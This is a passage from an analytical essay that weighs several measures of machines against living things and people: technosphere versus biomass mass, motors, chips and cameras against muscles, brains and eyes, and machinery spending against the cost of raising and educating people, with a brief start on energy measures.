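Pasture, cropland and trawled sea floor explain only part of the gap. Together they weigh about 11 trillion tonnes, and removing them would still leave 19 trillion. Most of the rest lies under towns and villages. Even if every object in Elhacham and colleagues' total stood inside a city, they would make up only a tenth of the urban mass. The remainder is rubble, landfill and reworked soil, which is 8 to 10 metres deep in the historic core of London.

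In the World Economic Forum's *Out of balance* (2020), Zalasiewicz and Mark Williams explain the difference in much the same way. The smaller figure leaves out earth moved for foundations, waste rock from mines, ploughed soil and sediment trapped behind dams. People now move nearly a third of a trillion tonnes of rock and earth a year in building and mining, about ten times the yearly growth in the objects they keep.

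The larger figure is also much less certain. Zalasiewicz and colleagues call it "highly preliminary", and it depends largely on the thicknesses they assumed. Assuming an urban layer 1 metre thick instead of 2 would remove 5.5 trillion tonnes, or five times the mass of everything in use. As a check, they divided the mass on land by the area that people have modified and found an average thickness of 26.6 cm, which is within their assumed range of 10 to 200 cm. This check is nearly circular, because the average of thicknesses in that range would almost have to fall within it. The estimate may well be right to within a factor of a few. It is a reasonable measure of how much ground people have disturbed, but a poor measure of what machines hold, because it includes land that machines have ploughed but no longer hold.

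### Whether the crossover has a date

Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and a co-author of Zalasiewicz's 30-trillion-tonne estimate, doubts that anyone can date the crossover. In Stone (2020), *Human-made materials now equal weight of all life on Earth*, he praises the study's illustrations of human influence but says the date is "not a question of scientific precision". He argues that there are too many ways to calculate such numbers and too many uncertainties in each. Elhacham agrees that the data are uncertain and names plant biomass as the biggest problem.

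Elhacham and colleagues argue in their defence that, under a range of definitions, human-made mass overtakes living mass either in the decade before 2020 or in the two decades after it. This holds for waste, farm trees and wet mass, but their own results for carbon dioxide and earthworks put the crossover in 1996 and 1975. Under the 30-trillion-tonne boundary it would be earlier still, probably before 1900, because less than a third of today's cropland would be enough to outweigh all life.

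The crossover dates also make the definitions look more alike than they are. If human-made mass doubles every 20 years, a definition that counts twice as much of it moves the crossover by only 20 years. The 62 years between 1975 and 2037 therefore correspond to a roughly eightfold disagreement about the ratio of human-made mass to living mass. Ellis is right about the date, and the shares in the table show the disagreement more plainly. Zalasiewicz's reply in the same article concerns the overall pattern of growth since the early twentieth century instead, which he thinks different statistics could hardly change. He is also right, because no plausible correction would cancel a 33-fold increase.

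### What newer estimates change

The 6% error on human-made mass describes uncertainty within one model, and different models disagree by much more. Streeck and colleagues compared 32 studies and found that the highest global estimate for a given kind of structure was typically 2.1 times the lowest. The factor was 1.6 for roads and 7 for non-residential buildings. Errors in separate categories can cancel in the sum, so the total is probably more accurate than these factors suggest, but 6% still looks too low.

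The Vienna group has since rebuilt its model. *From extraction to end-uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the stock had reached 1,093 Gt in 2016, about a tenth more than the older series implies for that year. If biomass was about 1,100 Gt, the two masses were equal around 2016 rather than 2020. The new date is within the original estimate's six-year margin and, unlike that estimate, doesn't depend on projecting the stock forward.

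This check is not fully independent, because the same institute supplied the data for the 2020 comparison. Satellites provide a partly independent test. Galbraith and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplies building volumes measured from space by typical amounts of material per cubic metre. It gives 547 Gt for the world's buildings in 2019, with an error of 25%, while the rebuilt model gives 524 Gt for 2016. The two figures are close, and buildings are about half of the total, so the satellite estimate is useful support for the model.

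Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks are mostly stored in nonliving pools*, also provide new evidence on the mass of life. They used observations to work out where the carbon that land absorbed between 1992 and 2019 went. Land gained about 35 Gt of carbon, but living matter changed by only 1 Gt, give or take 7. In dry mass that is about 2 Gt, give or take 16, so the flat line for biomass is well supported for those years. It is less certain before 1990, because vegetation models are the only source for that period. These models wrongly put most of the recent gain in living matter, and they may have misjudged earlier changes too.

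Galbraith and colleagues put the net growth of human-made mass at 110 million tonnes a day, or about 40 Gt a year. If the stock was 1,154 Gt in 2020 and has since grown by 30 to 40 Gt a year, it weighs between 1,330 and 1,400 Gt in 2026. If biomass hasn't changed, human-made mass is now about 55% or 56% of the combined total when biomass is weighed dry, and 38% or 39% when it is weighed wet.

Scientific American and the World Economic Forum both reported that human-made mass would reach three times the mass of life by 2040, but the underlying projection of 3 trillion tonnes includes waste. Stone gives 2.2 trillion tonnes for objects in use, which would be twice the dry mass of life, or 67% of the two combined. Both figures assume that growth continues at its recent pace.

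### Why the total does not measure machines

The mass behind the 55% share is mostly buildings and roads, so the figure doesn't show that machines are taking over. Galbraith and colleagues attribute about half of the total to buildings and a third to transport infrastructure. Very little of this material came from living things. Elhacham and colleagues point out that people made it by transforming rocks and minerals, which are orders of magnitude more plentiful than biomass. Buildings therefore have a similar composition to the Earth's crust. According to *Atomic Building Blocks of Global Buildings*, oxygen, silicon, calcium, iron and aluminium make up about 89% of the mass of a typical building and about 91% of the mass of the crust.

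A large human-made total could still harm living things, for example by covering their habitat, but adding a tonne of concrete doesn't remove a tonne of material from a forest. Concrete also doesn't act, and a house uses energy only through the machines inside it. Most houses are built for people to live in. If governments built homes for everyone who lacks one, the human-made share would rise because people's lives had improved.

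The breakdown by material gives a rough upper limit on the mass of machines. Hardly any machine contains much concrete, gravel, brick or asphalt, and the remaining metal, wood, paper, glass and plastic weigh 62 Gt. Even if all of that were machinery, including the steel bars inside concrete and the paper in books, the machine share would be 5% against all life. Wiedenhofer and colleagues count much less, 13 Gt for all machinery, vehicles and short-lived products together, or about 1% against all life. Without those things, the human-made share would fall from 50% to 49.7%.

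## Weighing only the working parts of machines and animals

That 1% is so low mainly because of plants, and most of a tree is wood, which holds the tree up but doesn't sense or move anything. Tyler's narrower measure leaves out such structure and weighs only the working parts of animals and machines: sensors, which take in information about the world, processors, which manipulate it, and actuators, which turn it into action. We can then compare eyes with cameras, brains with chips, and muscles with motors.

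Later estimates allow a rough test of his claim that nature was ahead in all three. None of these estimates separates working parts from frames and casings, so the test has to start with whole machines and whole animals.

### Movable objects and animals

The closest published comparison is by Galbraith and colleagues, who divide the technosphere into fixed things, such as buildings and roads, and movable ones. The movable part weighs about 17 Gt, or 1.6% of the technosphere. All the world's animals weigh about 20 Gt wet or 4 Gt dry. If every movable object were a machine, machines would make up 46% of the combined weight of machines and animals using the animals' wet weight, and 81% using their dry weight.

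| Movable objects | Mass (Gt) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicles | 3 | 2 |
| Equipment for manufacturing goods | 2 | 3 |
| Equipment for construction | 2 | 3 |
| Furnishings | 1.3 | 5 |
| Information storage, processing and display | 1 | 5 |
| Storage and logistics | 1 | 3 |
| Equipment for processing materials | 0.8 | 5 |
| Equipment for extracting and converting energy | 0.7 | 5 |
| Ships and boats | 0.6 | 2 |
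| Equipment for growing and collecting food | 0.6 | 5 |
| Clothing | 0.4 | 5 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 3–10 |

The error factor of 3 means multiplying or dividing the 2 Gt estimate by 3, so the true mass very probably lies between about 0.7 and 6 Gt. Construction equipment could therefore easily outweigh all the world's vehicles. Aircraft, which are part of "everything else", weigh only about 2 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the mass of human brains.

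Several of these categories are not machines. Excluding furnishings, clothing, and storage and logistics (such as boxes, bags and shipping containers) subtracts 2.7 Gt and leaves about 13 Gt. Wiedenhofer and colleagues' total for machinery, vehicles and short-lived products is also 13 Gt, but this is weak confirmation because Galbraith and colleagues relied on the same model. The 13 Gt still includes some books, saucepans, hand tools and truck trailers. It probably leaves out lifts and boilers, since the categories treat a building's integral plumbing and wiring as part of the building. If machines weigh 13 Gt, they make up 39% of the combined mass of machines and animals when animals are weighed wet, and 76% when they are weighed dry. If the true mass of machines were half or twice that, the share by wet weight would be 25% or 57%.

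### How researchers estimated the mass of machines

Galbraith and colleagues started from the Vienna group's model, which divides the world's material stock among 13 broad end uses, and spread those totals over their own categories. For vehicles, ships and aircraft, they also used an inventory from Matitia's McGill University thesis, *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass* (2022). Matitia multiplied the number of registered vehicles by typical weights, such as 1,352 kg for a small or mid-size car and 7,448 kg for a heavy truck. Statistical models filled in the countries with no vehicle counts. This inventory is why vehicles have one of the smallest error factors.

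Nobody has counted the world's industrial machines, so Matitia's thesis estimates their mass from steel. It assumes that mechanical equipment contains 15 to 16% of the 35 Gt of steel in use, or about 5.5 Gt, and infers the amounts of other materials from the composition of a single 18-tonne machine for lifting heavy loads. The percentage comes from the World Steel Association, whose figures of this kind usually describe the steel that each sector uses in a year. If this one does too, it overstates machines' share of the steel in use, because machines wear out sooner than buildings.

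Other entries are just as rough. Matitia's average tractor weight of 12 tonnes comes from 203 John Deere and Caterpillar products, but most of the world's farmers use something much smaller. The inventory counts only the steel in household appliances and only the plastic in consumer electronics.

A newer inventory gives a similar total. *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus of buildings, transport, electricity, machinery* (van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues, 2026) found 81 tonnes of material in use per person, 97.5% of it in buildings and transport infrastructure. The remaining 2.5% is about 2 tonnes per person, or roughly 16 Gt worldwide. That includes furniture and the electricity network, so machines alone should weigh less. The paper also notes that data on machinery still exist only for broad sectors.

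### Metal in the machinery stock

Economic records offer another way to estimate how much machinery there is. *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the metal that went into making machinery each year. It then converts those yearly amounts into a stock using assumed lifetimes.

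Making machinery required 30% of the world's metal production in 2019. The metal footprint of all machinery in service rose from 3.3 Gt in 2000 to 7.3 Gt in 2019, growing twice as fast as the world economy. China accounted for 2.3 Gt of the 2019 total and the United States for 1.1 Gt, though China had half as much per person as the United States.

A machine's metal footprint counts all the metal used along its supply chain, including metal that doesn't end up in the machine. If a factory cuts a 70 kg part from 100 kg of steel, the footprint is at least 100 kg. Jiang and colleagues had no reliable data on such losses and warn that their figures may overstate the stock. But they also leave out machines that households buy, such as washing machines and presumably family cars, because national accounts treat these as consumption rather than investment.

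The footprint is still a useful check on the movable masses. Galbraith and colleagues' categories for industrial, energy, farming, food-processing and medical equipment, plus ships, total 7.7 Gt. If 90% of that is metal, these machines contain 6.9 Gt of metal, excluding trucks. The 7.3 Gt footprint has to cover the same machines, all company vehicles, office furniture and the metal lost in production. The movable masses for industry therefore look somewhat too high, though the excess is well within their stated errors.

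Company accounts would give much too low a figure for the weight of working machines. Accountants write down a machine's value faster than it wears out, so a machine with a book value of zero can still run, and it weighs as much as it did when new. A vehicle is expected to lose half its value by its fifth year, but most vehicles stay on the road for longer. When Jiang and colleagues removed machines from the stock at the rate they are physically retired, the stock in Japan, the United States and Germany was two to three times as large as when they used the depreciation rate. The gap is smaller in China, where more of the machinery is new.

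The footprint grew by about 4.3% a year. If the mass of machines has grown at the same rate since around 2019, when it was 13 Gt, machines weigh about 17 or 18 Gt in 2026. That would be 47% of the combined mass of machines and animals, counting animals at their wet weight and assuming their total mass hasn't changed.

### Three working parts compared

Tyler's comparison requires assumptions about how much of a machine's or an animal's mass each part makes up. The estimates below use 8.2 billion people with an average body mass of 50 kg, including children, and 20 Gt of animals by wet weight. Masses are in millions of tonnes (Mt).

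| Working parts | Machines | People | All animals | Machine share against people | Machine share against animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and muscles | 2,000 | 164 | 8,000 | 92% | 20% |
| Chips and brains | 0.15 | 11 | 100 | 1% | 0.15% |
| Cameras and eyes | 0.075 | 0.12 | 20 | 38% | 0.4% |

Animals as a whole are ahead of machines in all three rows, so Tyler's claim about working parts holds on these assumptions. It should have held by a wider margin in 2009, when there were fewer machines. But machines are far ahead of people in actuators, with a share above the lower of his two takeover thresholds.

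### Motors and muscles

The estimate for muscle assumes that it makes up 40% of an animal's mass, as it roughly does in people. Motors are harder to estimate because Galbraith and colleagues count an engine as part of the vehicle it powers. In a car weighing 1,352 kg, the engine and gearbox might weigh 200 kg, or 15% of the total. Applying 15% to all 13 Gt of machines gives about 2 Gt of motors. If the right figure were 5% or 30%, motors would make up 8% or 33% of the combined mass of motors and animal muscle.

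Tyler noted that structural parts get mixed in with active ones, as they do here. An engine can't move a car without an axle and wheels, and a hydraulic ram is both a strut and an actuator. If including such parts raised the actuators to half of the machines' mass, the machine share would be 45%. Weighing everything dry raises the share more, to 56%, because animals then have only 1.6 Gt of muscle, assuming muscle is as watery as the rest of the body. Animals therefore lead in actuator mass only because of the water in their muscles.

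It isn't obvious that a kilogram of muscle and a kilogram of motor are worth the same. *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles* describes a result by Marden and Allen that suggests they are at least comparable. For animal and human-made motors that move things in a straight line, force grows with mass according to the same rule:

F ≈ 1,000 × m^(2/3)

Here F is the force in newtons and m is the motor's mass in kilograms. A 1 kg muscle and a 1 kg linear motor can each exert about 1,000 newtons, enough to hold up 100 kg. The exponent is two-thirds because force depends on a motor's cross-section and mass depends on its volume. A motor that is twice as long, wide and high has eight times the mass but four times the cross-section, so it exerts four times the force.

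The rule supports comparing single motors by weight, but comparing total weights can mislead because smaller motors exert more force per kilogram. One motor of 1,000 kg exerts 100,000 newtons, while a thousand motors of 1 kg exert a million newtons in total. Much of the world's muscle is in insects, small crustaceans and fish, so it can probably exert more force than the same mass of large machines. The rule doesn't cover the rotating engines in most vehicles.

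### Chips and brains

At 1.3 kg each, 8.2 billion human brains weigh about 11 million tonnes. The estimate for all animals assumes that nervous tissue makes up 0.5% of their mass.

We can estimate the mass of chips from shipments of silicon wafers, which manufacturers cut into chips. According to SEMI (2026), a chip industry trade association, suppliers shipped 12,973 million square inches of wafer in 2025. If the wafers are 0.775 mm thick and silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, that is about 15,000 tonnes. Ten years of shipments at this rate would be 150,000 tonnes. The silicon in use is probably less than that, because manufacturers grind many chips thinner and discard some of each wafer.

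Bare silicon is a strict definition of a processor, because a chip needs a circuit board to connect it to anything, and a brain's 1.3 kg includes its own wiring and blood vessels. If boards make up 5% of the 1 Gt of information devices, as in the office with 2,500 computers, they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 82% of the combined weight of boards and human brains. Counting whole devices raises the machine share to 99%, compared with 1% for bare silicon.

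The 1 Gt is doubtful too. It is about 120 kg per person, far more than the combined weight of a phone, a laptop and a television, and the category also covers information stored on paper. With an error factor of 5, the true figure could be as low as 24 kg per person. Better figures would have to come from taking devices apart. Babbitt, Madaka and colleagues (2020), in *Disassembly-based bill of materials data for consumer electronic products*, took apart 95 products and recorded the mass of the main materials and components, which manufacturers rarely disclose. A similar survey of servers and industrial controls would make the estimate much more reliable.

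The unclear line between processors and storage also affects this comparison. Brains store and process information in the same tissue, so a fair comparison should probably include computer memory. The wafer figure includes memory chips but not hard disks. A billion disks of 600 g would weigh 600,000 tonnes, four times as much as all the silicon. Adding them would raise machines' share against human brains from 1% to 7%.

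### Cameras and eyes

A person's two eyes weigh about 15 g, so humanity's eyes weigh about 123,000 tonnes. For other animals, the table assumes that eyes are 0.1% of body mass. For machines, it assumes 25 billion phone cameras of 1 g each and a billion larger cameras, such as security cameras, with 50 g of lens and sensor each, for a total of 75,000 tonnes. If the larger cameras weigh 500 g each with their casings, the machine total rises to 525,000 tonnes, and machines' share of the combined weight of cameras and human eyes rises from 38% to 81%.

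Eyes and cameras are only one kind of sensor. Machines also have microphones, thermometers and accelerometers, and people have ears, noses and skin. Skin is especially hard to classify because it senses touch and heat but also encloses the body. It weighs 3 kg per person, 200 times as much as the eyes. Counting it would reduce the cameras' share to 0.3%, although there would then be a good case for counting touchscreens too.

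### Whether plants have working parts

Tyler's scheme applies to "active agents", and it is debatable whether a plant is one. Plants move in response to their surroundings. Shoots bend towards light, roots grow downwards, and pores in the leaves open and close as the cells around them swell and shrink. But plants have no brain, and the same cells often do both the sensing and the moving.

Whether to count plants matters because there are about a trillion tonnes of dry plant matter. If only 1% of it counted as actuators, that would be 10 Gt, about six times the dry mass of all animal muscle, and the machine share of actuators by dry weight would fall from 56% to 15%. Leaving plants out seems reasonable if the aim is to compare things that act quickly and over a distance. But Tyler spoke of "nature's" working parts, which seems to include plants, and his claim is much more likely to be true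 if they count.

### Miniaturisation

Engineers keep making information devices smaller, so the devices' mass can fall as their capability rises. A 200 g phone has replaced a camera, a music player, a calculator and a satellite navigation unit that together might have weighed 1 kg. The owner relies on machines at least as much as before, but the mass of those machines has fallen by 80%.

Anyone who tracked the takeover by weighing the world's chips would also miss most of the change, because the number of transistors can grow much faster than the mass of silicon. Wafer shipments reached 3,573 million square inches in the second quarter of 2026, 7.4% more than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026). SEMI (2025) forecasts a total of 15,485 million square inches for 2028, which implies growth of about 6% a year from the 2025 level. Suppose the area grows by 6% a year for ten years while the number of transistors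 per square inch doubles every two years. The mass of silicon would then grow 1.8-fold and the number of transistors 57-fold.

Actuators can shrink less than processors, because lifting a tonne of gravel takes the same force however advanced the excavator is. Their mass is therefore a better guide to what they can do, though still a crude one. Mass could fail completely as a measure of processors. If engineers built a processor that matched a human brain and weighed 1 g, 8.2 billion of them would weigh 8,200 tonnes. Machines could then equal the thinking capacity of everyone alive with a share of less than 0.1% by mass.

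## The cost of building machines, against the cost of raising people

Money puts a chip, an excavator and a child's schooling into a single unit, which weight can't do in any useful way. That is presumably why Tyler thought a comparison of construction costs would appeal to economists. He didn't develop the idea, but there are two obvious ways to do it. The yearly version compares flows of spending:

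yearly share = E / (E + R + S)

Here E is spending on new machinery and equipment, R is the cost of raising children, and S is the cost of educating them. The stock version compares what already exists:

stock share = K / (K + H)

K is the value of produced capital, meaning the buildings, equipment and other lasting assets that people have made. H is human capital, the value of people's capacity to work and earn.

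The yearly share for the United States is about a third, counting only money. The stock share for the world is about 35%, but most of that is not machinery. Both figures depend heavily on how one prices a person.

### What it costs to produce a person

Economists have compared workers with machines since at least 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that a workman's improved dexterity may be considered "in the same light as a machine" (quoted in Abraham and Mallatt, *Measuring Human Capital*, 2022). Smith meant only acquired skills, and their cost is the cost of education or apprenticeship.

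Ernst Engel, a nineteenth-century German statistician, costed the whole person. He approached the value of human life "from the cost side", as Houthakker (2008) puts it in *Engel, Ernst (1821–1896)*. His short book of 1883, *Der Kostenwerth des Menschen* (The Cost of Man), also proposed a scale for weighting the consumption of people of different ages and sexes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engel, Ernst*. Engel assumed that a child costs some amount c up to birth and in the first year, and that the yearly cost then rises by a tenth of c with each year of age. The total by age x is:

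cost = c × [1 + x + 0.1 × x(x + 1)/2]

He set c at 100 marks for the lower class and 300 for the upper. A lower-class 20-year-old had therefore cost 4,200 marks and an upper-class one 12,600. This is a problem when measuring the machines' share, because if all parents in a country spent three times as much on raising their children, its population would count for three times as much.

The American economist John Kendrick made the first thorough attempt to put rearing costs into a country's accounts. In *Conceptual Foundations of the Study* (Kendrick, 1976), he argued that it was inconsistent to count the cost of educating someone as investment but not the cost of producing the body and mind being educated. He was answering economists such as Mary Jean Bowman, who had objected that calculating a return on the spending that builds people's bodies is meaningless unless those people are slaves.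 The objection has less force here, because calculating machines' share of resources requires only the cost of raising people, not the return on it.

Kendrick also argued that children compete with other investments for the same funds. Parents cover the cost of a child partly by consuming less and partly by saving less. He expected this to affect household purchases of durable goods most directly. His argument is better support for Tyler's claim that people and machines compete than Tyler's own ecological argument, because a family may have to choose between a second child and a second car.

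To work out the cost of raising a child, he counted the rearing costs of all children up to age 14, including those who died before they could work, much as a mining company spreads the cost of dry holes over its successful ones. He left out tobacco and spirits, as well as the household's durable goods, which he had already counted as equipment. For students aged 14 and over, he counted the wages they gave up by staying in school. He put education, training, job mobility and half of all health spending into a separate category of human investment.

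The next table shows equipment's share, calculated from the stocks in Kendrick's *Total Capital Stock, by Type and Sector, in Relation to Income* (1976). Equipment here includes what households and governments own, such as cars.

| Equipment compared with | Prices | 1929 | 1948 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing costs only | Current | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| Rearing costs only | 1958 | 36% | 43% | 49% |
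| All human investment | Current | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| All human investment | 1958 | 20% | 23% | 25% |

Equipment grew a lot over 40 years relative to rearing costs alone. When education, health and mobility are included, equipment's share in current prices hardly changed, because Americans were spending so much more on schooling. The value of the population's education and training rose from $226 billion to $3.3 trillion. Tyler's phrase "constructing humans" could fit either comparison, but the broader one seems fairer. The price of a machine includes its design and programming, so the cost of a person should include education.

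### Pricing people by their future earnings

The rival method values people by what they will earn rather than by what they cost. The English statistician William Farr used it in the 1850s, and Jorgenson and Fraumeni (1989), in *The Accumulation of Human and Nonhuman Capital, 1948–84*, turned it into a full set of accounts for the United States. They assumed that a person's income at each future age would match what people of that age, with the same sex and education, were earning at the time. They raised those incomes by 2% a year for economic growth, weighted each year's income by the chance of surviving to earn it, and discounted it at 4% a year because future money is worth less than money now.

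Suppose someone starts on $50,000 a year, works for 40 years and is certain to survive that long. At a 4% discount rate, that person's human capital is about $1.4 million if earnings grow 2% a year, and $1.03 million if they don't grow.

Jorgenson and Fraumeni found that human wealth was more than eleven times as large as all other wealth, so the nonhuman share was at most about 8%. In Kendrick's figures for 1969, which count land and research as nonhuman, that share was 49%. Much of the gap arises because Jorgenson and Fraumeni included the value of unpaid time. They assumed that everyone has 14 usable hours a day, or 5,110 a year, and valued leisure and housework at the after-tax wage the person could have earned. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour after tax earns $40,000, and the other 3,110 hours add $62,200. For anyone over 74, they set the value of an hour to zero.

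Including leisure is defensible if the aim is to value human life broadly, but it makes the comparison with machines uneven, because a machine's price doesn't include a value for its idle hours. The cost method is closer to what Tyler proposed, while the income method is closer to how a buyer values a machine, by what it will produce.

The two methods disagree even when leisure is left out. Mallatt (2026), in *An Accounting Framework for Human Capital*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, applied both to formal education. Investment in education averaged 10% of GDP between 1994 and 2023 when measured by cost, and was 20% to 30% when measured by income. Mallatt treats the cost figure as a lower bound and interprets the difference as the return on education, which averaged about 17% a year. Abraham and Mallatt caution that income estimates are sensitive to the assumed earnings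 growth and discount rate, and they show that different assumptions can bring the two estimates together. The gap may therefore be partly a real return and partly a result of the assumptions.

### The world's produced and human capital

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) gives the latest worldwide figures. In 2020, human capital made up 60% of the world's wealth, produced capital 32%, and nature 8%. The stock share is therefore 32 / (32 + 60), or 35%.

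The World Bank's version of the lifetime-income method covers only the labour force, so small children and retired people add nothing to human capital. Its produced capital includes roads, urban land and intellectual property as well as machines. In Kendrick's 1969 figures, equipment was 27% of nonhuman capital. If the same proportion holds for the World Bank's produced capital, machines are worth about 9% of the world's wealth, and their share against human capital is 13%. That proportion also depends on accounting values, which fall faster than machines wear out.

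After adjusting for prices, produced capital per person grew by 47% between 1995 and 2020, while human capital per person grew by 9%. Working backwards from the 2020 split, this would mean that produced capital's share of the two combined rose from roughly 28% to 35%. The change looks smaller in each year's prices, at least for human capital, whose share of all wealth was only slightly lower in 2020 than in 1995, according to the summary of the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024*.

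### One year of American spending

The yearly share is easier to calculate for a single country. In 2023, the latest year in Mallatt's education figures, American businesses spent about $1.4 trillion on equipment.

The US Department of Agriculture made the last official estimate of the cost of raising a child. It estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 to raise a child born in 2015 to age 17, or about $300,000 in 2023 prices. Childcare and education make up 16% of that. Excluding them leaves about $252,000 and avoids counting schooling twice, though it also omits some paid childcare. There were 3.6 million US births in 2023, so raising that year's babies will cost about $0.9 trillion.

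Mallatt estimates the cost of education in 2023 at $2.2 trillion in 2017 prices, or about $2.6 trillion in 2023 prices. This includes the wages students forgo and the time parents spend on their children's education. Mallatt finds that counting education as an investment, valued at cost, raises GDP by only 2.6% on average, because most of the spending is already in GDP as consumption. The part not already in GDP, which should be mainly unpaid time, was therefore about $0.7 trillion in 2023, leaving $1.9 trillion in money.

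Parents also spend a lot of time on children outside schoolwork. The table assumes 72 million children and a value of $20 per hour of care. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| What counts | Machines | People | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 1.4 | 2.8 | 33% |
| Add unpaid time spent on education | 1.4 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Also add 1 hour of parental care per child per day | 1.4 | 4.0 | 26% |
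| Make that 5 hours | 1.4 | 6.1 | 19% |
| Money only, with machines that households buy | 2.2 | 2.8 | 44% |

One hour a day is a modest estimate of the time a parent gives a child undivided attention. The figure is closer to five hours if it includes time when the parent is cooking or working with the child in the room. It's hard to say which is right, since a parent who is cooking would have cooked anyway. But unpaid care is large enough to change the cost comparison, and leaving it out understates the cost of raising a person.

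The last row adds perhaps $0.8 trillion for household cars, appliances and electronics. Kendrick pointed out that national accounts oddly leave these out of investment; a washing machine counts if a laundromat buys it but not if a family does. Since a family car is a machine in the usual sense, 44% is arguably a better money-only figure than 33%.

Valuing education by income would lower the machines' share. Mallatt's income-based estimates run from $4.4 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year in 2017 prices. If the 2023 figure lies in that range, the machines' share is between 16% and 18%, counting only business equipment.

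Machines' yearly shares based on costs are mostly higher than their 21% share of Kendrick's stock for 1969. This is partly because the estimates differ in dates and coverage, and partly because machines have shorter lives, which raises their share of any flow.

### Spending on AI data centres

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced plans for roughly $650 billion of capital spending that year, mostly for AI data centres. That is nearly half of what all American businesses spent on equipment in 2023. It is also about $180,000 for every baby born in the United States in a year, compared with the $252,000 it costs to raise one.

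Only part of the $650 billion belongs in the yearly share. Some of it pays for land and buildings, some goes to sites in other countries, and the 2023 equipment total already includes an earlier round of servers. If $400 billion of it were additional equipment in the United States, and nothing else changed, the money-only share would rise from 33% to 39%. That would be a large change for four companies to make in three years. In Kendrick's figures, equipment's share, measured against all human investment, never changed by more than a few percentage points over 40 years, though his figures measure stocks, which change more slowly than flows.

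### When machines get cheaper

The machine share of spending can fall while the number of machines rises sharply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on AI and $100 billion on raising children, so the machine share is 50%. If it spends only $80 billion on AI the next year and the same amount on children, the share drops to 44%. But at a thirteenth of the price, that $80 billion buys more than ten times as much AI of the same quality as $100 billion did the year before.

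Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of a result, which also depends on software improvements, and server prices have not fallen nearly as fast. Spending on AI has risen as AI has become cheaper. So far, the cost share has probably moved in the right direction but greatly understated the growth in machine capability.

The same thing happened more slowly in Kendrick's data. Between 1929 and 1969, the price of equipment rose 2.2-fold and the price of education and training rose 3.5-fold. In constant prices, the amount of equipment grew 4.6-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for all human investment. Equipment's share therefore rose from 20% to 25% in constant prices, but only to 21% in current prices, mostly because teachers and doctors had become more expensive relative to equipment.

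Constant prices are the usual remedy, but they work badly for goods that change quickly. Valuing today's computing at 1958 prices would give an absurdly large sum, since nobody in 1958 could have bought it at any price. The result would also depend almost entirely on the base year. It makes more sense to report the cost share with a physical quantity, such as the number of chips.

### Wages on both sides

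Part of the cost of a machine is the wages of the people who made it, and part of the cost of raising a child is spending on machines. Transport is about 15% of the Department of Agriculture's estimate of the cost of raising a child, and most of that is cars and fuel. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on machines, of which $60 billion ends up as wages, and $100 billion on children, of which $15 billion goes on machines. The machines' simple share of the total is 50%. If the wages are counted as spending on people and the $15 billion as spending on machines, the totals become $55 billion for machines and $145 billion for people, and the machines' share falls to 27.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first is based on what people are buying and the second on whom or what the money ultimately pays for.

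Wages cause a more serious problem for the income method. If AI halved everyone's expected earnings and nothing else changed, the World Bank's 60 units of human capital would become 30, and the produced share would rise from 35% to 52%, even though there were no more machines and just as many people with the same skills. A milder version of this has already happened. Karakulah, Lange and Naikal (2021), in *Human Capital*, attribute the decline in rich countries' share of the world's human capital to slow wage growth, roughly 1% a year, and an ageing labour force.

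The income method also builds in existing inequalities in pay and employment. According to the World Bank, women held 37% of the world's human capital in 2020, and 15% in South Asia, well below their share of the population. The method shouldn't be presented as a count of people or of what they receive, but it may still be useful as a warning. A collapse in human capital would mean that employers no longer needed people much, which is the first stage of the takeover Tyler described.

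The cost method is less exposed to falling wages, but it still depends on them. Mallatt values students' time by what similar students earn and parents' time by what elementary school teachers earn. If AI made teenagers unemployable, the forgone wages of a 17-year-old in school would fall to zero, and the measured investment in that student would fall too, even if the lessons stayed the same.

### What buyers are paying for

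People rarely buy a machine for its own sake, so the cost comparison is a weaker guide to society's priorities than Tyler expected. When a hospital buys an incubator to keep babies alive, the purchase raises the machine share. School buses and dialysis machines also raise it, though they too serve people. A data centre is harder to classify, because the same servers might be used both to tutor children and to replace workers.

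Spending also depends on who can collect the returns. A company that buys a robot owns it and keeps what it earns, but a company that pays for a child's education has no claim on the adult's wages, so families and governments pay for most education. Kendrick found in *Summary and Research Agenda* (Kendrick, 1976) that human capital in the business economy earned a gross return of 11.7% in 1969, compared with 9.9% for nonhuman capital, and concluded that society had been underinvesting in people. Underinvestment may also partly explain Mallatt's much higher return on education, though that return also compensates for risk, because a student can't spread the investment over several careers.

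If people are underfunded for this reason, a high machine share could partly reflect that companies can own machines but not people. Governments could lower the share by spending more on schools, even if machine purchases stayed the same. The share would also fall if a recession made companies postpone equipment orders, and it would rise if couples had fewer children.

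## Energy and physical work

Energy avoids the main problem with money as a measure, because a joule is the same amount whatever it costs. Machines and bodies both use energy all the time, so their rates of use can be compared directly in watts. The difficulty is deciding which energy to count and who it is for.

### Early attempts to measure mechanisation

In *Measures of Change in Mechanization*, a chapter of a book for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jerome (1934) used sixty years of US census figures on the horsepower installed in factories to study how fast machines were replacing human effort. Installed horsepower rose from 1.14 per wage earner in 1869 to 4.86 in 1929. Jerome pointed out that this measure doesn't give a ratio of machine work to non-machine work, because it leaves out work done by hand.

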